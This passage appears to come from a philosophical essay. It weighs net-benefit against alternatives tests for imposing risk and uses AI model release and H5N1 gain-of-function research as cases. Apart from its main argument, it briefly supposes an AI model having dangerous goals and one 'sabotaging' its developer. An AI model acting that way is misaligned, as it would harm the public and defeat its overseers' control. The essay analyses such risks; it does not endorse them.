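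They disagree about Vaccine 2. Frick judges complaints beforehand (*ex ante*) and prefers Vaccine 2. If full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, against 8 for Vaccine 1. Whatever happens, whoever chose Vaccine 2 can tell every child that it was the best choice for that child. Those who judge complaints afterwards (*ex post*) choose Vaccine 1, because with Vaccine 2 some child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally took this view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

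Rüger objects that Frick's view gives too much weight to ignorance about who the victim will be. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must let him either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, and so has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should then let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

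One way to avoid this result is to discount a complaint only for objective chance and not for ignorance, as *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes. When a developer releases an AI model, the model either has dangerous goals or does not, even if nobody can tell which. On this proposal, the developer probably could not treat the public's complaint as small because of its own ignorance.

Whether complaints are judged before or after the outcome is known matters most when a tiny individual risk falls on a very large number of people. Endörfer imagines ten million people who live under flight paths, never fly, and each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. Their complaints are tiny beforehand compared with what passengers would lose without flights, but afterwards about ten people will have been severely injured, and each has a stronger complaint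 than any passenger. An AI model that gave everyone in the world a one-in-a-million risk of death would raise the same dispute. Contractualists may therefore compare the same options and choose differently, so the argument supports making the comparison more strongly than it supports any particular result.

The main objection to the argument is that if a single foreseeable severe injury is enough to reject a practice, as the *ex post* view implies, then air travel and much of ordinary life would have to stop. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that many of the principles contractualists propose are actually forms of aggregation, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to everyday risks.

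The alternatives test avoids the second of these outcomes because it considers only options that secure comparable benefits. People under a flight path can use it to demand proper maintenance but not an end to flying, since nothing else moves passengers as far and as fast. Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer quotes, would permit commercial aviation on roughly these terms, with standards of care for operators and compensation for anyone hurt. Endörfer adds that the compensation is hard to explain on the *ex ante* view, because a complaint that was tiny beforehand seems to justify only a tiny payment.

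But Fried's suspicion about hidden aggregation remains. Someone must decide how much maintenance is enough, and it is hard to see how to do that without weighing higher fares for many passengers against injuries to a few people on the ground. Defenders of this argument may therefore have to accept some adding up of benefits and harms across people. The alternatives test would then mainly rule out risks that the developer could remove with little burden on anyone.

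Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, turns the concern for individuals into a method. The analyst identifies who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the same three roles to AI in *Ethical risk for AI*, with self-driving taxis as one example. They argue that people who cannot influence decisions about an AI system depend on those who can, and are at risk of domination by them. The decision-makers are responsible for the risks they impose. This supports the first half of the argument, but the alternatives test also requires the further, plausible claim that a responsible decision-maker would look for a safer way to provide the service.

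### A harmful part of a beneficial package

The claim that the benefits of AGI outweigh its risks, which the Google DeepMind researchers made, covers a very large package. It might contain medical discoveries, automated office work and help with computer attacks, all arriving at a speed that developers partly control. Someone could agree with the claim and still object to one part:

1. The net-benefit test applies to whatever package someone puts forward.
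2. A package can have a net benefit even if one part of it does more harm than good.
3. If the developer can remove that part and keep the rest, the smaller package is a better option.
4. Therefore, the net benefit of the whole does not justify including the part, and the developer must compare the package with and without it.

Suppose an AI model's general abilities bring 60 units of benefit and 10 of harm. The developer adds detailed help with laboratory work on viruses, which brings 5 units of benefit and 25 of harm. Together these bring 65 units of benefit and 35 of harm, so the model passes the net-benefit test by 30. Without the laboratory help, it would pass by 50.

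A net-benefit test allows more harm when the rest of the package is more valuable. In this example, the developer could add anything with a net harm of less than 50 units and the package would still pass. If the general abilities had a net benefit of 5,000 units, the developer could add a part with a net harm of 4,000. The problem is worse for advanced AI than for most products because its supporters expect enormous benefits. If AI will cure many major diseases, almost any avoidable harm could pass in the same package. A developer that always chose the package with the highest net benefit would remove the harmful part anyway. This is one reason to think a separate alternatives test is redundant.

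Hansson describes a related effect in the regulation of risk. Officials must divide decisions into manageable groups, and the grouping can strongly influence what they decide. For example, protecting workers from radiation may get a different priority depending on whether it is grouped with other radiation issues or with other workplace issues. But he also gives a reason to group decisions together. Chance evens out over many cases, so if compulsory seat belts reduce expected deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people a year will actually survive. An expected total is a much less reliable guide to the result of a single, rare decision. It is therefore reasonable to judge many choices by a common rule, as long as someone checks whether any of them could be made differently.

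One objection is that a package can't always be divided into parts that make sense to judge separately. Half a bridge costs a lot of money and is useless, so someone who tested each half separately would never build one. An AI model's abilities are also hard to separate, since the knowledge that helps one person design a vaccine may help another make a virus more dangerous. If every part had to pass on its own, a critic could block almost any project by dividing it into small enough parts.

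The argument, however, requires comparing the whole package with and without a part, rather than judging each part on its own. That comparison includes any damage that removing the part does to the rest. The second half of a bridge is worth building because the first half is useless without it. In the AI example, suppose that removing the laboratory help also prevents other medical uses worth 20 units. Removal then avoids 25 units of harm and loses 25 units of benefit, so the two packages come out equal. If removal lost any more benefit, the developer would have a good reason to keep the laboratory help.

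This reply leaves a practical problem, because ten optional features make 1,024 possible packages, and nobody will assess them all. Removing one feature at a time is manageable, but it can miss two features that are dangerous only in combination, or two safeguards that work only together. The bundling argument is most useful when somebody can already identify a removable part, such as open access to one dangerous ability, and show roughly what would be lost without it.

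### Ranking risks without measuring them

The arguments so far assume that people can estimate harms and benefits well enough to compare them. Koessler and colleagues distrust current estimates of AI risk, and Hansson gives a more general reason for doubt. For people outside a technical field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the danger. If engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident, the chance that they miscalculated may well be greater.

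Because of problems like these in environmental policy, Mary O'Brien argues in *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (2000) that officials should spend less effort calculating how much harm is acceptable and more on *alternatives assessment*, examining the advantages and disadvantages of a range of options. She gives the example of a woman about to cross an icy river. Risk assessors assure the woman that wading across is safe enough, but she refuses because there is a bridge, which she can prefer without knowing her exact chance of drowning.

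O'Brien's proposal suggests this argument:

1. The net-benefit test requires estimates of the total benefits and harms of a practice.
2. For a new technology, such estimates are often unreliable.
3. People can sometimes tell which of two options is riskier without knowing how risky either one is.
4. Decision-makers should make use of the comparisons they can make reliably.
5. Therefore, they should compare a risky practice with its alternatives and not rely only on an estimate of its net benefit.

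The third premise is true when the options share the same unknowns. Suppose criminals will try to misuse an AI model between 10 and 10,000 times, and nobody can narrow the range. With open access 10% of attempts succeed, and with vetted access 1% do. The expected number of successful attacks is between 1 and 1,000 with open access, and between 0.1 and 100 with vetted access. The expected number with vetted access is always a tenth of the number with open access, because the number of attempts is the same in both calculations. Someone who estimated each risk separately might miss this and conclude that nobody can say which option is safer, because the two ranges overlap.

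Two options are also easy to rank when one is the same as the other with an added protection. Anthropic faced such a choice when it decided to postpone training until it had improved security. The company did not need to estimate the probability of theft to conclude that better security would reduce it.

Good theory can help when direct observation fails. Hansson gives the example of pouring a little hot water into a lake. No thermometer could detect the effect, but we know from physics that the lake is warmer, and that two buckets of hot water would warm it more than one. Health risks often have to be judged this way. As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, studies of human populations can reliably detect only increases in risk of about 10% or more. For a disease that kills 10% of people, a substance that killed one additional person in 100 might therefore escape notice, whereas most proposed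 limits of concern are between one in 100,000 and one in a million. If two substances both have effects within that gap, it may be impossible to rank them by studying the people exposed, but a scientist who understood how they damage cells might still be able to tell which is worse.

Options are much harder to rank when they carry different kinds of risk. Keeping an AI model inside the company prevents outside criminals from using it directly, but leaves the risks of theft, misuse by employees and sabotage by the model itself. A newer model may follow instructions more reliably than an older one but do more damage when it fails. Ranking such options requires estimating how likely and how serious each kind of harm is, which the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. An alternative can also look safer only because fewer people have studied it.

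Even a reliable ranking of options by risk may not be enough to choose between them. Suppose vetting users reduces benefits by 5 units and each successful attack does 1 unit of harm. With 10 attempts, vetting prevents an expected 0.9 successful attacks, which is less than the benefit lost. With 10,000 attempts, it prevents 900 and is clearly worthwhile. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a developer that knows only the ranking cannot tell whether to vet its users. This is the most damaging objection to the argument, because safety measures usually reduce benefits.

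How damaging it is depends on the version of the alternatives test. The strict version, which forbids an option only if another gives at least the same benefit with less harm, requires only rankings of benefits and of harms. The least-harm version requires a ranking of harms and a judgement about which options provide enough benefit. Only the trade-off version requires knowing how much the options differ, and a rough estimate may be enough. In the example, vetting is worthwhile if criminals will make more than about 56 attempts. A developer that expects between 500 and 5,000 attempts therefore knows enough to choose vetting, but one whose estimate ranges from 20 to 200 does not.

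## Arguments that net benefit is enough

Defenders of the net-benefit test can argue that a proper calculation of net benefit already takes the alternatives into account, so a separate requirement to beat safer alternatives is redundant. They can also argue that this requirement is too demanding and may even leave people less safe.

### Counting forgone options as costs

Economists treat the best option that a person gives up as a cost of the one she chooses, and call it the *opportunity cost*. A student who spends a year at university pays the fees and also gives up a year's wages. The same idea gives a simple argument against a separate alternatives test:

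1. The costs of a practice include the net benefit of the best option it displaces.
2. A practice passes the net-benefit test only if its benefits exceed all its costs.
3. A practice with a better alternative therefore fails, because what it displaces is worth more than it is.
4. Therefore, the net-benefit test already rules out whatever a comparison with alternatives would rule out.

The earlier example of four ways to handle a trained model shows how this works. Full release brings 100 units of benefit and 40 of harm. Subtracting that harm and the 85 units of net benefit that restricted release would have yielded leaves −25. Restricted release brings 95 units of benefit and 10 of harm. Subtracting that harm and the 60 units of net benefit that full release would have yielded leaves 25.

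The trade-off version of the alternatives test, under which extra benefit must justify extra harm, leads to the same option. For any two options, the extra benefit minus the extra harm is simply the difference between their net benefits. So the option with the highest net benefit beats every safer option, and every riskier option loses to it. This holds whatever weight one gives to harm, as long as both calculations use the same weight. But the weight can change which option comes out on top:

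| Option | Net benefit if harm counts once | Net benefit if harm counts six times |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 60 | −140 |
| Restricted release | 85 | 35 |
| Narrow tool | 48 | 38 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

At the higher weight, restricted release fails the trade-off version too. It offers 45 more units of benefit than the narrow tool, but its 8 extra units of harm now count as 48.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not help a developer that wants to stop its analysis once it has shown a net benefit. The developer cannot know the opportunity cost of full release until it compares full release with the other options. Counting it means measuring full release against the best available alternative instead of against no release.

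There is also a practical reason to name the alternatives openly. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein notes that people dislike losses far more than they like equal gains, and so give too little attention to the benefits they forgo. He makes the point against excessive caution, but a developer could overlook a forgone safer product for the same reason.

Even if both sides agree to count forgone options, they can still disagree about how much weight to give harm and which options to include. Full release, for example, passes again if nobody thinks of restricted release. They can also disagree about whether an option can be good without being the best. The narrow tool passes under the trade-off version but fails the opportunity-cost calculation, falling 37 units short when harm counts once. The redundancy argument therefore replaces the trade-off version with a stricter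 rule, which is odd for an argument meant to show that a net benefit is enough.

### The case of ordinary driving

Almost any activity has a safer version. Someone driving to the cinema could go a little slower, take the bus or watch a film at home. This suggests an objection:

1. An ordinary driver nearly always has a safer way to get much the same benefit.
2. The alternatives test forbids a practice whenever such an option is available.
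3. So the test forbids ordinary driving.
4. Ordinary driving is permissible.
5. Therefore, the alternatives test is wrong.

Whether the second premise is true depends on which version of the alternatives test is used. Suppose the trip to the cinema is worth 100 units to the driver at 30 miles per hour and imposes 2 units of expected harm on others. At 25 miles per hour it is worth 97 and imposes 1. By bus it is worth 60 and imposes 0.1. The strict version permits 30 miles per hour because no other option yields 100. The trade-off version also permits it if harm and benefit count equally, since the extra speed adds 3 units of benefit and 1 of harm. If harm counts six times as much, the driver must slow down to 25, but he may still take the car, because its 37 extra units of benefit over the bus outweigh the 0.9 extra units of harm even at that weight. Only the least-harm version could require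 him to take the bus, and only if the floor on benefit were 60 or lower.

The objection therefore defeats a rule that always demands the safest tolerable option. It also weakens the trade-off version, but much less. If 25 miles per hour strikes the best balance, that version implies that a driver going 26 acts wrongly, which most people would find fussy. The rule would avoid this problem if it required a gross imbalance before condemning him, as some safety laws do.

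Defenders of a right not to be put at risk face the same objection, and *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two replies. Defenders can say that a risk violates the right only above some threshold, or they can drop the claim that rights are absolute. Supporters of the alternatives test could adopt the threshold too, so that nobody would have to look for a safer option when the risk is tiny. The developer of the AI model described earlier, which poses a tiny risk to everyone in the world, would be exempt only if the threshold applied to each person's risk separately. The model would cause thousands of expected deaths, compared with far less than one for a car trip that has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. A threshold on total expected harm would therefore exempt the trip but not the model.

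Drivers also have an excuse that is less available to developers. A book review in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that people who drive or walk down the street both impose risks and suffer them. The hospital patients in the earlier example impose no matching risk on the developer. A driver could hardly compare the options before every trip, so speed limits and vehicle standards replace much of that comparison. Large training runs are rare and expensive enough for a developer to compare the options before each one.

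### Permission to do less than the best

The fussy verdict on the driver points to a more general complaint. People often act well without doing the best they could, and nobody blames them for it. A developer might argue as follows:

1. Morality often permits an act that does less good than another available act.
2. A developer may permissibly withhold a model altogether.
3. Releasing a model with a net benefit does more good than withholding it.
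4. Therefore, a developer may release it, even if a restricted version would be better still.

Horton's case of the two children, described earlier, casts doubt on the step to the conclusion, because saving one child seems wrong when the rescuer could save both without sacrificing anything more. But the conclusion might still hold if there is a general permission to choose an option that is good enough, even when a better one is available.

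*Satisficing* means choosing an option that is good enough. Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* traces the idea to economists, who introduced it to reduce the effort of searching for something better. In its simplest moral form, an act is permissible if it brings about at least a certain amount of good. That minimum can be a fixed amount or a share of the best available result. If the minimum is fixed at 50 units, full release is permissible because its net benefit is 60. If the minimum is 70% of the best result, or 59.5 units, full release barely passes, and at 75% it fails.

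Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of satisficing consequentialism and rejects them all because they let people prevent a better outcome. Suppose a developer has scheduled a restricted release that will bring a net benefit of 85 units if no one interferes. An executive removes the restrictions, and the net benefit falls to 60. Simple satisficing permits this because 60 is still above the bar of 50. That permission is hard to justify, since she took extra trouble to make things worse.

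Chappell agrees that this result is absurd and proposes a revised rule to avoid it. Under his rule, an act is permissible if and only if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself. The executive therefore acts wrongly under this rule, assuming that leaving the schedule alone would have been no harder for her.

Chappell measures burdens by the willpower they require rather than by the size of the loss. In his example, you set up a large donation to charity while sleepwalking and wake to find that the transfer is real. Letting it stand may take much less willpower than deciding to donate would have, though you lose the same amount either way. If he is right, lost revenue alone would not excuse a developer that refused to add safeguards; the people in charge would have to find the decision to add them very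 hard to make. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, reports that philosophers have widely rejected satisficing for more than twenty years, and his title shows that Chappell's version has not persuaded him.

The first premise also draws support from *supererogation*, the idea that some good acts go beyond duty. The standard example is J. O. Urmson's soldier, who sacrifices himself to save his friends. Dale Dorsey (2013) observes that the soldier would certainly have had a duty to save them if he could have done so without sacrifice. Benn (2017), in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, likewise argues that such acts are optional because of what the person gives up compared with the alternatives. A company that releases a profitable product is not making a sacrifice of this kind. It may have to give something up if it restricts the product, though, and the question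 is how much it must give up.

*Supererogation and Optimisation* compares several views about how much good an optional good deed must do. According to one, Symmetry, if you would have to bear a cost to secure a benefit when nothing else was at stake, you must also bear that extra cost for that extra benefit while doing an optional good deed. Suppose a developer would have a duty to spend $1 million to prevent a certain harm if that were its only decision. Under Symmetry, it must also spend the money when it releases a model that nobody required it to release. A rival view, Disconnection, denies that people must make the best use of their optional sacrifices.

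However, these permissions protect people from having to make sacrifices for others, whereas a developer that chooses full release makes other people bear the risk. Many philosophers recognise two exceptions to the duty to promote the good, which Muñoz describes in *From Rights to Prerogatives*. *Restrictions* forbid us from harming others, while *prerogatives* permit us not to harm ourselves. A prerogative lets a rescuer keep his arms, but it does not let him break a stranger's arm to save himself some trouble. Kagan warns against confusing the complaint that a moral theory demands too much with the complaint that it permits too much, by allowing some people to be sacrificed for others. Critics of full release make the second complaint about the net-benefit test, so a developer does not answer them by saying that morality limits what it must sacrifice.

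The permission probably covers small risks, since people are allowed to drive to the cinema when they could take the bus. It becomes harder to defend as the risk to others grows and the person imposing it saves less by avoiding the safer option.

The trade-off version already lets the developer do less than the best by choosing the narrow tool, which does less good and less harm than restricted release. But it forbids full release, even though full release has a higher net benefit than the narrow tool, at 60 units against 48. This asymmetry makes sense if injuring people is worse than failing to help them, though someone who cares only about totals will find it inconsistent. Users who would have benefited from restricted release lose 45 units if the developer offers only the narrow tool, but the developer has not injured them. Chappell's theory gives the difference between doing and allowing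 harm no fundamental importance, so a developer that relied on his view could not give that reason for treating the two cases differently. The developer would also have to show that the safer choice was too burdensome.

### Risks of the safer option

Removing one danger can create another. Graham and Wiener, in *Risk versus Risk*, collect cases in which efforts to protect health or the environment had this effect, such as bans on dangerous chemicals that led to the use of riskier substitutes. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Wiener calls the danger that a measure is meant to reduce the *target risk*, and any danger that it increases a *countervailing risk*. An argument for going ahead with a beneficial practice can start here:

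1. Safer-looking options often carry countervailing risks, which people tend to overlook.
2. Finding and checking these options takes time, and people go without the benefits while they wait.
3. These losses can exceed the harm that a safer option would avoid.
4. Therefore, a developer whose model already has a net benefit may do better to release it than to look for an alternative.

For example, a developer that withholds a model that can find software flaws keeps it from criminals, but also from engineers who would repair those flaws. In the four-option example, restricted release is 25 units better than full release. If the estimate missed more than 25 units of harm caused by restricting release, full release would be the better choice.

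Wiener's evidence on airbags shows the strength and limits of this argument. According to American figures from 1997, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, so they passed a net-benefit test. Making them less powerful would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could do better on both counts, an improvement Wiener calls a *risk-superior* move, but engineers have to look beyond the first two designs to find it. The study of countervailing risks therefore supports comparing options more fully, including their side effects, and gives no reason to stop at the first design that does more good than harm.

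Claims about countervailing risks also need checking, because some, as Wiener notes, are exaggerated. For example, workers who remove asbestos face dangers, but the relevant figure is how much more dangerous the job is than the work they would otherwise do. Wiener also thinks that three decades of risk regulation had almost surely done more good than harm. Sunstein, citing Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, adds that a rule aimed at one risk may also reduce others.

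The cost of searching is a separate problem. Wiener recommends minimising the sum of two costs, that of analysing and addressing countervailing risks and that of leaving them unaddressed. The same approach can tell a developer how long to look for a safer option. Suppose full release would bring its 60 units evenly over 24 months, after which a newer model makes this one obsolete. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance of finding a restricted version worth 85 units over the same period. If the search took no time, the developer could expect 72.5 units. Each month of delay loses one twenty-fourth of that, or about 3 units, so the search is worth at most about four months. (Nick Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence weighs the cost of delay on a much larger scale.)

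A developer can reduce the burden of searching for safer alternatives by searching while it trains the model. That burden is also no excuse for rejecting a safer option that someone has already found. A company that has offered earlier models through restricted release already knows how to do so, and has therefore done most of the search.

### Sunstein on precaution

A rule that requires people to avoid risk may be impossible to follow. Sunstein makes this argument against the *precautionary principle*, which in its strong form requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but keep good drugs from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power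 may lead a country to burn more coal.

Sunstein gives the example of arsenic in drinking water. A stricter American limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives annually or more than a hundred. But some researchers think that costly regulation itself shortens lives by making people poorer, and one estimate is that every $7.25 million in costs leads to one death. At that rate, the stricter limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse this figure, but he argues that anyone who acts on worst cases has to consider it, and that the strong principle then forbids both the stricter limit and the weaker one.

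The alternatives test avoids this paralysis if it counts every option's harms, including those of doing nothing. Sunstein himself asks regulators to take a wide view of the risks. He accepts a weak precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify inaction, and he does not object to "prudent avoidance", or taking inexpensive steps to reduce possible risks. Restricted release would be such a step in the four-option example. He also grants that turning from nuclear power and coal to solar power and similar sources may be sensible, though he notes that these may be expensive or impractical.

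Sunstein later defended more caution about the gravest risks. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes two principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst cases when a catastrophe is possible.

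Restricted release can provide an option of this kind. Suppose the 40 units of expected harm from full release come from a 90% chance of 10 units and a 10% chance of 310, and that a trial with vetted users would reveal which figure is correct. The developer could then move to full release if the harm were low, for a net benefit of 90 units, or keep the restrictions if it were high, for a net benefit of 85. The expected result is 89.5 units, minus whatever benefit users lose during the trial, compared with 60 for immediate full release. The trial is especially important if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it could not later recall them.

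Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three grounds for special care about catastrophes. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians may delay precautions that they would have to pay for now but that would bring benefits much later. Third, *risk*, where one can assign probabilities, differs from *uncertainty*, where one cannot. This last ground strengthens O'Brien's case against relying on estimates of net benefit alone.

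Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply precaution to the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about the probability, but argue that international law still requires states to regulate the danger. Sunstein's earlier objection can also apply here. If advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, then refusing to build it also risks catastrophe. This may be a reason against a permanent ban, but it is a much weaker reason against a safer way of building the same technology, unless the extra time or restrictions would make the pandemic much harder to prevent.

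## Dangerous experiments with pathogens and AI models

In research ethics, the two tests are separate, and a study has to pass both. The best-known statement of them is *The Nuremberg Code*, ten principles for experiments on people that American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. Under the sixth principle, a form of proportionality, the risk should never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. The second is a form of necessity, under which an experiment should yield results for the good of society that are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". An experiment on prisoners might save many lives and still violate the second principle if doctors could have learned the same thing from existing medical records.

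The Common Rule, a set of American regulations on research with human subjects that many federal agencies share, contains a similar pair of duties. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a review committee may approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects and the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, including the importance of the knowledge. To minimise risk, researchers must avoid exposing subjects unnecessarily and, where appropriate, use procedures that the subjects are undergoing anyway. For instance, if a doctor is about to draw a patient's blood, the researchers should take their sample then so that the patient doesn't need a second needle.

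The Common Rule's duty to minimise risk is narrower than the Code's second principle because it mainly concerns how researchers carry out a study, whereas the Code's principle also covers whether society could get the results in some other way. Under the Common Rule, committees must also ignore the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, which seems to include the chance that somebody later uses it to make a weapon. Both sets of rules were written to protect research subjects, who agree to take part and can leave, unlike people who might catch a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

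### Making bird flu more transmissible

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. That year, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin created versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans in influenza research. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve into a pandemic virus and which mutations would make this possible. Scientists call such work *gain-of-function* research because the virus gains an ability, although most research of that kind is harmless.

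*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argues that these experiments fail both of the Code's requirements. It begins with the risk. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had about two staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, a programme of ten laboratories working for ten years would have an expected 0.2 infections and about an 18% chance of at least one (the paper says "nearly 20%"). The paper also cites an estimate that an influenza infection acquired in a laboratory has at least a 10% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying 18% by 10% gives a chance of just under 2% that the programme would start a large outbreak. Simple models of how outbreaks begin put the chance of spread between 5% and 60%, which would make the chance of a large outbreak between about 1% and 11%.

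A 2% chance is high when the possible harm is a pandemic. According to Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby later estimated that such an accident would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Even at the lowest figure, a 2% chance means about 40,000 expected deaths. The programme would have to save more people than that just to pass the net-benefit test.

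Fouchier rejected the calculation. In CIDRAP's *Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies*, he pointed out that the American figures came from only 11 infections in seven years. None involved a virus, none was fatal and none spread to another person. He later estimated that, with his own laboratory's precautions, an accident would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Galvani replied, in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, that the new viruses would probably spread more easily than the bacteria behind the American figures, and that viruses had escaped from high-security laboratories abroad and infected other people. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Fouchier attributed these to laboratories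 that fell short of international standards, but if the research spreads to more laboratories, some of those might fall short too.

They also disagreed about whether research had ever caused a pandemic. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was genetically identical to one from 1950, as if it had been kept frozen. Lipsitch and Galvani thought a laboratory accident was the most likely explanation. Fouchier called that speculation and suggested that the strain might have come from a vaccine test, though he agreed that somebody had made a mistake.

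*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports an estimate by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy the US government hired to assess the research. Gryphon put the chance that an accident in American work of this type would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, or 0.02% to 1% over ten years. That is lower than Lipsitch and Galvani's estimate but far higher than Fouchier's. The figures are not strictly comparable, because they cover different numbers of laboratories and a large outbreak need not become a pandemic. But even a 0.02% chance would mean 400 expected deaths over the decade if a pandemic killed 2 million people.

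### The safer methods and the reply

If the experiments were the only way to prepare for a pandemic, a risk of this size might be worth taking. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that there were better ways. They proposed:

- computer models of the virus's proteins
- laboratory tests of single proteins, for instance to see how well they attach to human cells
- experiments with viruses that cannot reproduce
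- comparisons of the genes of human and bird viruses
- animal experiments with altered seasonal influenza, to which people already have some immunity
- work on drugs, on faster vaccine production and on a "universal" vaccine against many strains.

They expected several of these methods to be more informative as well as safer. Mutations in influenza often have different effects in different strains, which is called *epistasis*. When scientists put mutations from the ferret experiments into a more recent H5N1 strain, it did not gain the same ability to attach to human cells. A list of dangerous mutations from one laboratory strain may therefore be a poor guide to the viruses in wild birds. Cheaper methods let scientists study many more strains.

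Fouchier answered that the safer research was important and already under way, but that only experiments with infectious viruses could settle how bird flu adapts to mammals. Lipsitch and Galvani had granted that a full understanding would eventually require intact viruses. Kawaoka warned that relying on seasonal influenza could mislead scientists, because H5N1 multiplies much faster and infects different cells and organs. He also thought the experiments had already proved useful, because some experts had doubted that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, and the ferret results gave governments a reason to keep stockpiling vaccines. The results could also help governments decide which circulating strains to make vaccines against.

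The stockpiling argument is weak because the United States had already stored tens of millions of doses, as Lipsitch and Galvani noted. The argument about choosing strains depends on mutations having similar effects in different viruses, which the evidence on epistasis calls into question.

Critics also argued that a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall had a better reply to this criticism. They observed that if it is right, the experiments are also less dangerous than the critics fear. But this reply does not answer the objection based on epistasis, because a laboratory strain that can spread among people is dangerous whether or not its mutations would have the same effect in any other strain.

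In 2017, Adam, Magee and colleagues found in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the promised benefits had still not materialised. Supporters could answer that basic research often takes longer to produce benefits, and that governments had held this research back. In 2024, shortly after H5N1 infected a child in California, the Los Angeles Times' *Restrictions on gain of function research have hobbled H5N1 bird flu fight* argued that the restrictions had caused harm of their own.

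### The same question or the same benefit

Both sides accepted that researchers should use a safer method if one was available, but they disagreed about what that method had to achieve. In 2013, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted criteria for funding this research. One criterion, which Patterson sets out in *Proposed Framework on HPAI H5N1 GOF Research*, was that no feasible and less risky method could address "the same scientific question". Lipsitch and Galvani wanted officials to ask instead whether a safer method could provide the same benefit to public health.

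Suppose a scientist proposes to find out which mutations let a particular H5N1 strain spread through the air between ferrets, hoping to reduce deaths in a pandemic.

| Alternative | Does it answer the scientist's question? | Could it reduce pandemic deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| The same experiment with stronger containment and vaccinated staff | Yes | Yes, as much as the original |
| Tests of single proteins | Only in part | Yes, by helping to identify dangerous strains |
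| Comparison of human and bird virus genes | No, though it may suggest likely mutations | Yes, in the same way |
| Altered seasonal influenza in animals | No, it is a different virus | Perhaps, if the results carry over |
| Faster vaccine production | No | Yes |
| A universal vaccine | No | Yes, if it works |

Under the HHS wording, only the first row is a full substitute, so officials may ask for a safer laboratory but will rarely have grounds to ask for different research. Under Lipsitch and Galvani's wording, all six rows count as possible alternatives, and the scientist has to explain why the experiment is better than spending the same money on something else, such as vaccine production. Fouchier could be right that nothing else would prove how bird flu adapts to mammals and still lose the argument. Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that their alternatives might not answer exactly the same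 question, but they thought this did not matter, because understanding transmission is not an end in itself when the research puts lives at risk.

HHS kept the narrow wording when it revised its rules in 2017, and narrowed it further by requiring that the alternative be "equally efficacious". Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, doubts that any experiment would fail this requirement, because changing the method usually changes the question. He allows for rare exceptions. For example, a scientist could use a weakened virus, or the protein alone, to learn whether an altered protein attaches to human cells.

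Evans reports that Gryphon Scientific's study examined 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza research and found gain-of-function work uniquely useful for 9 of them. For coronaviruses, it was uniquely useful for 3 of 13. The narrow wording therefore seems to leave out other research that could also help with most of these goals, even if it addressed different questions.

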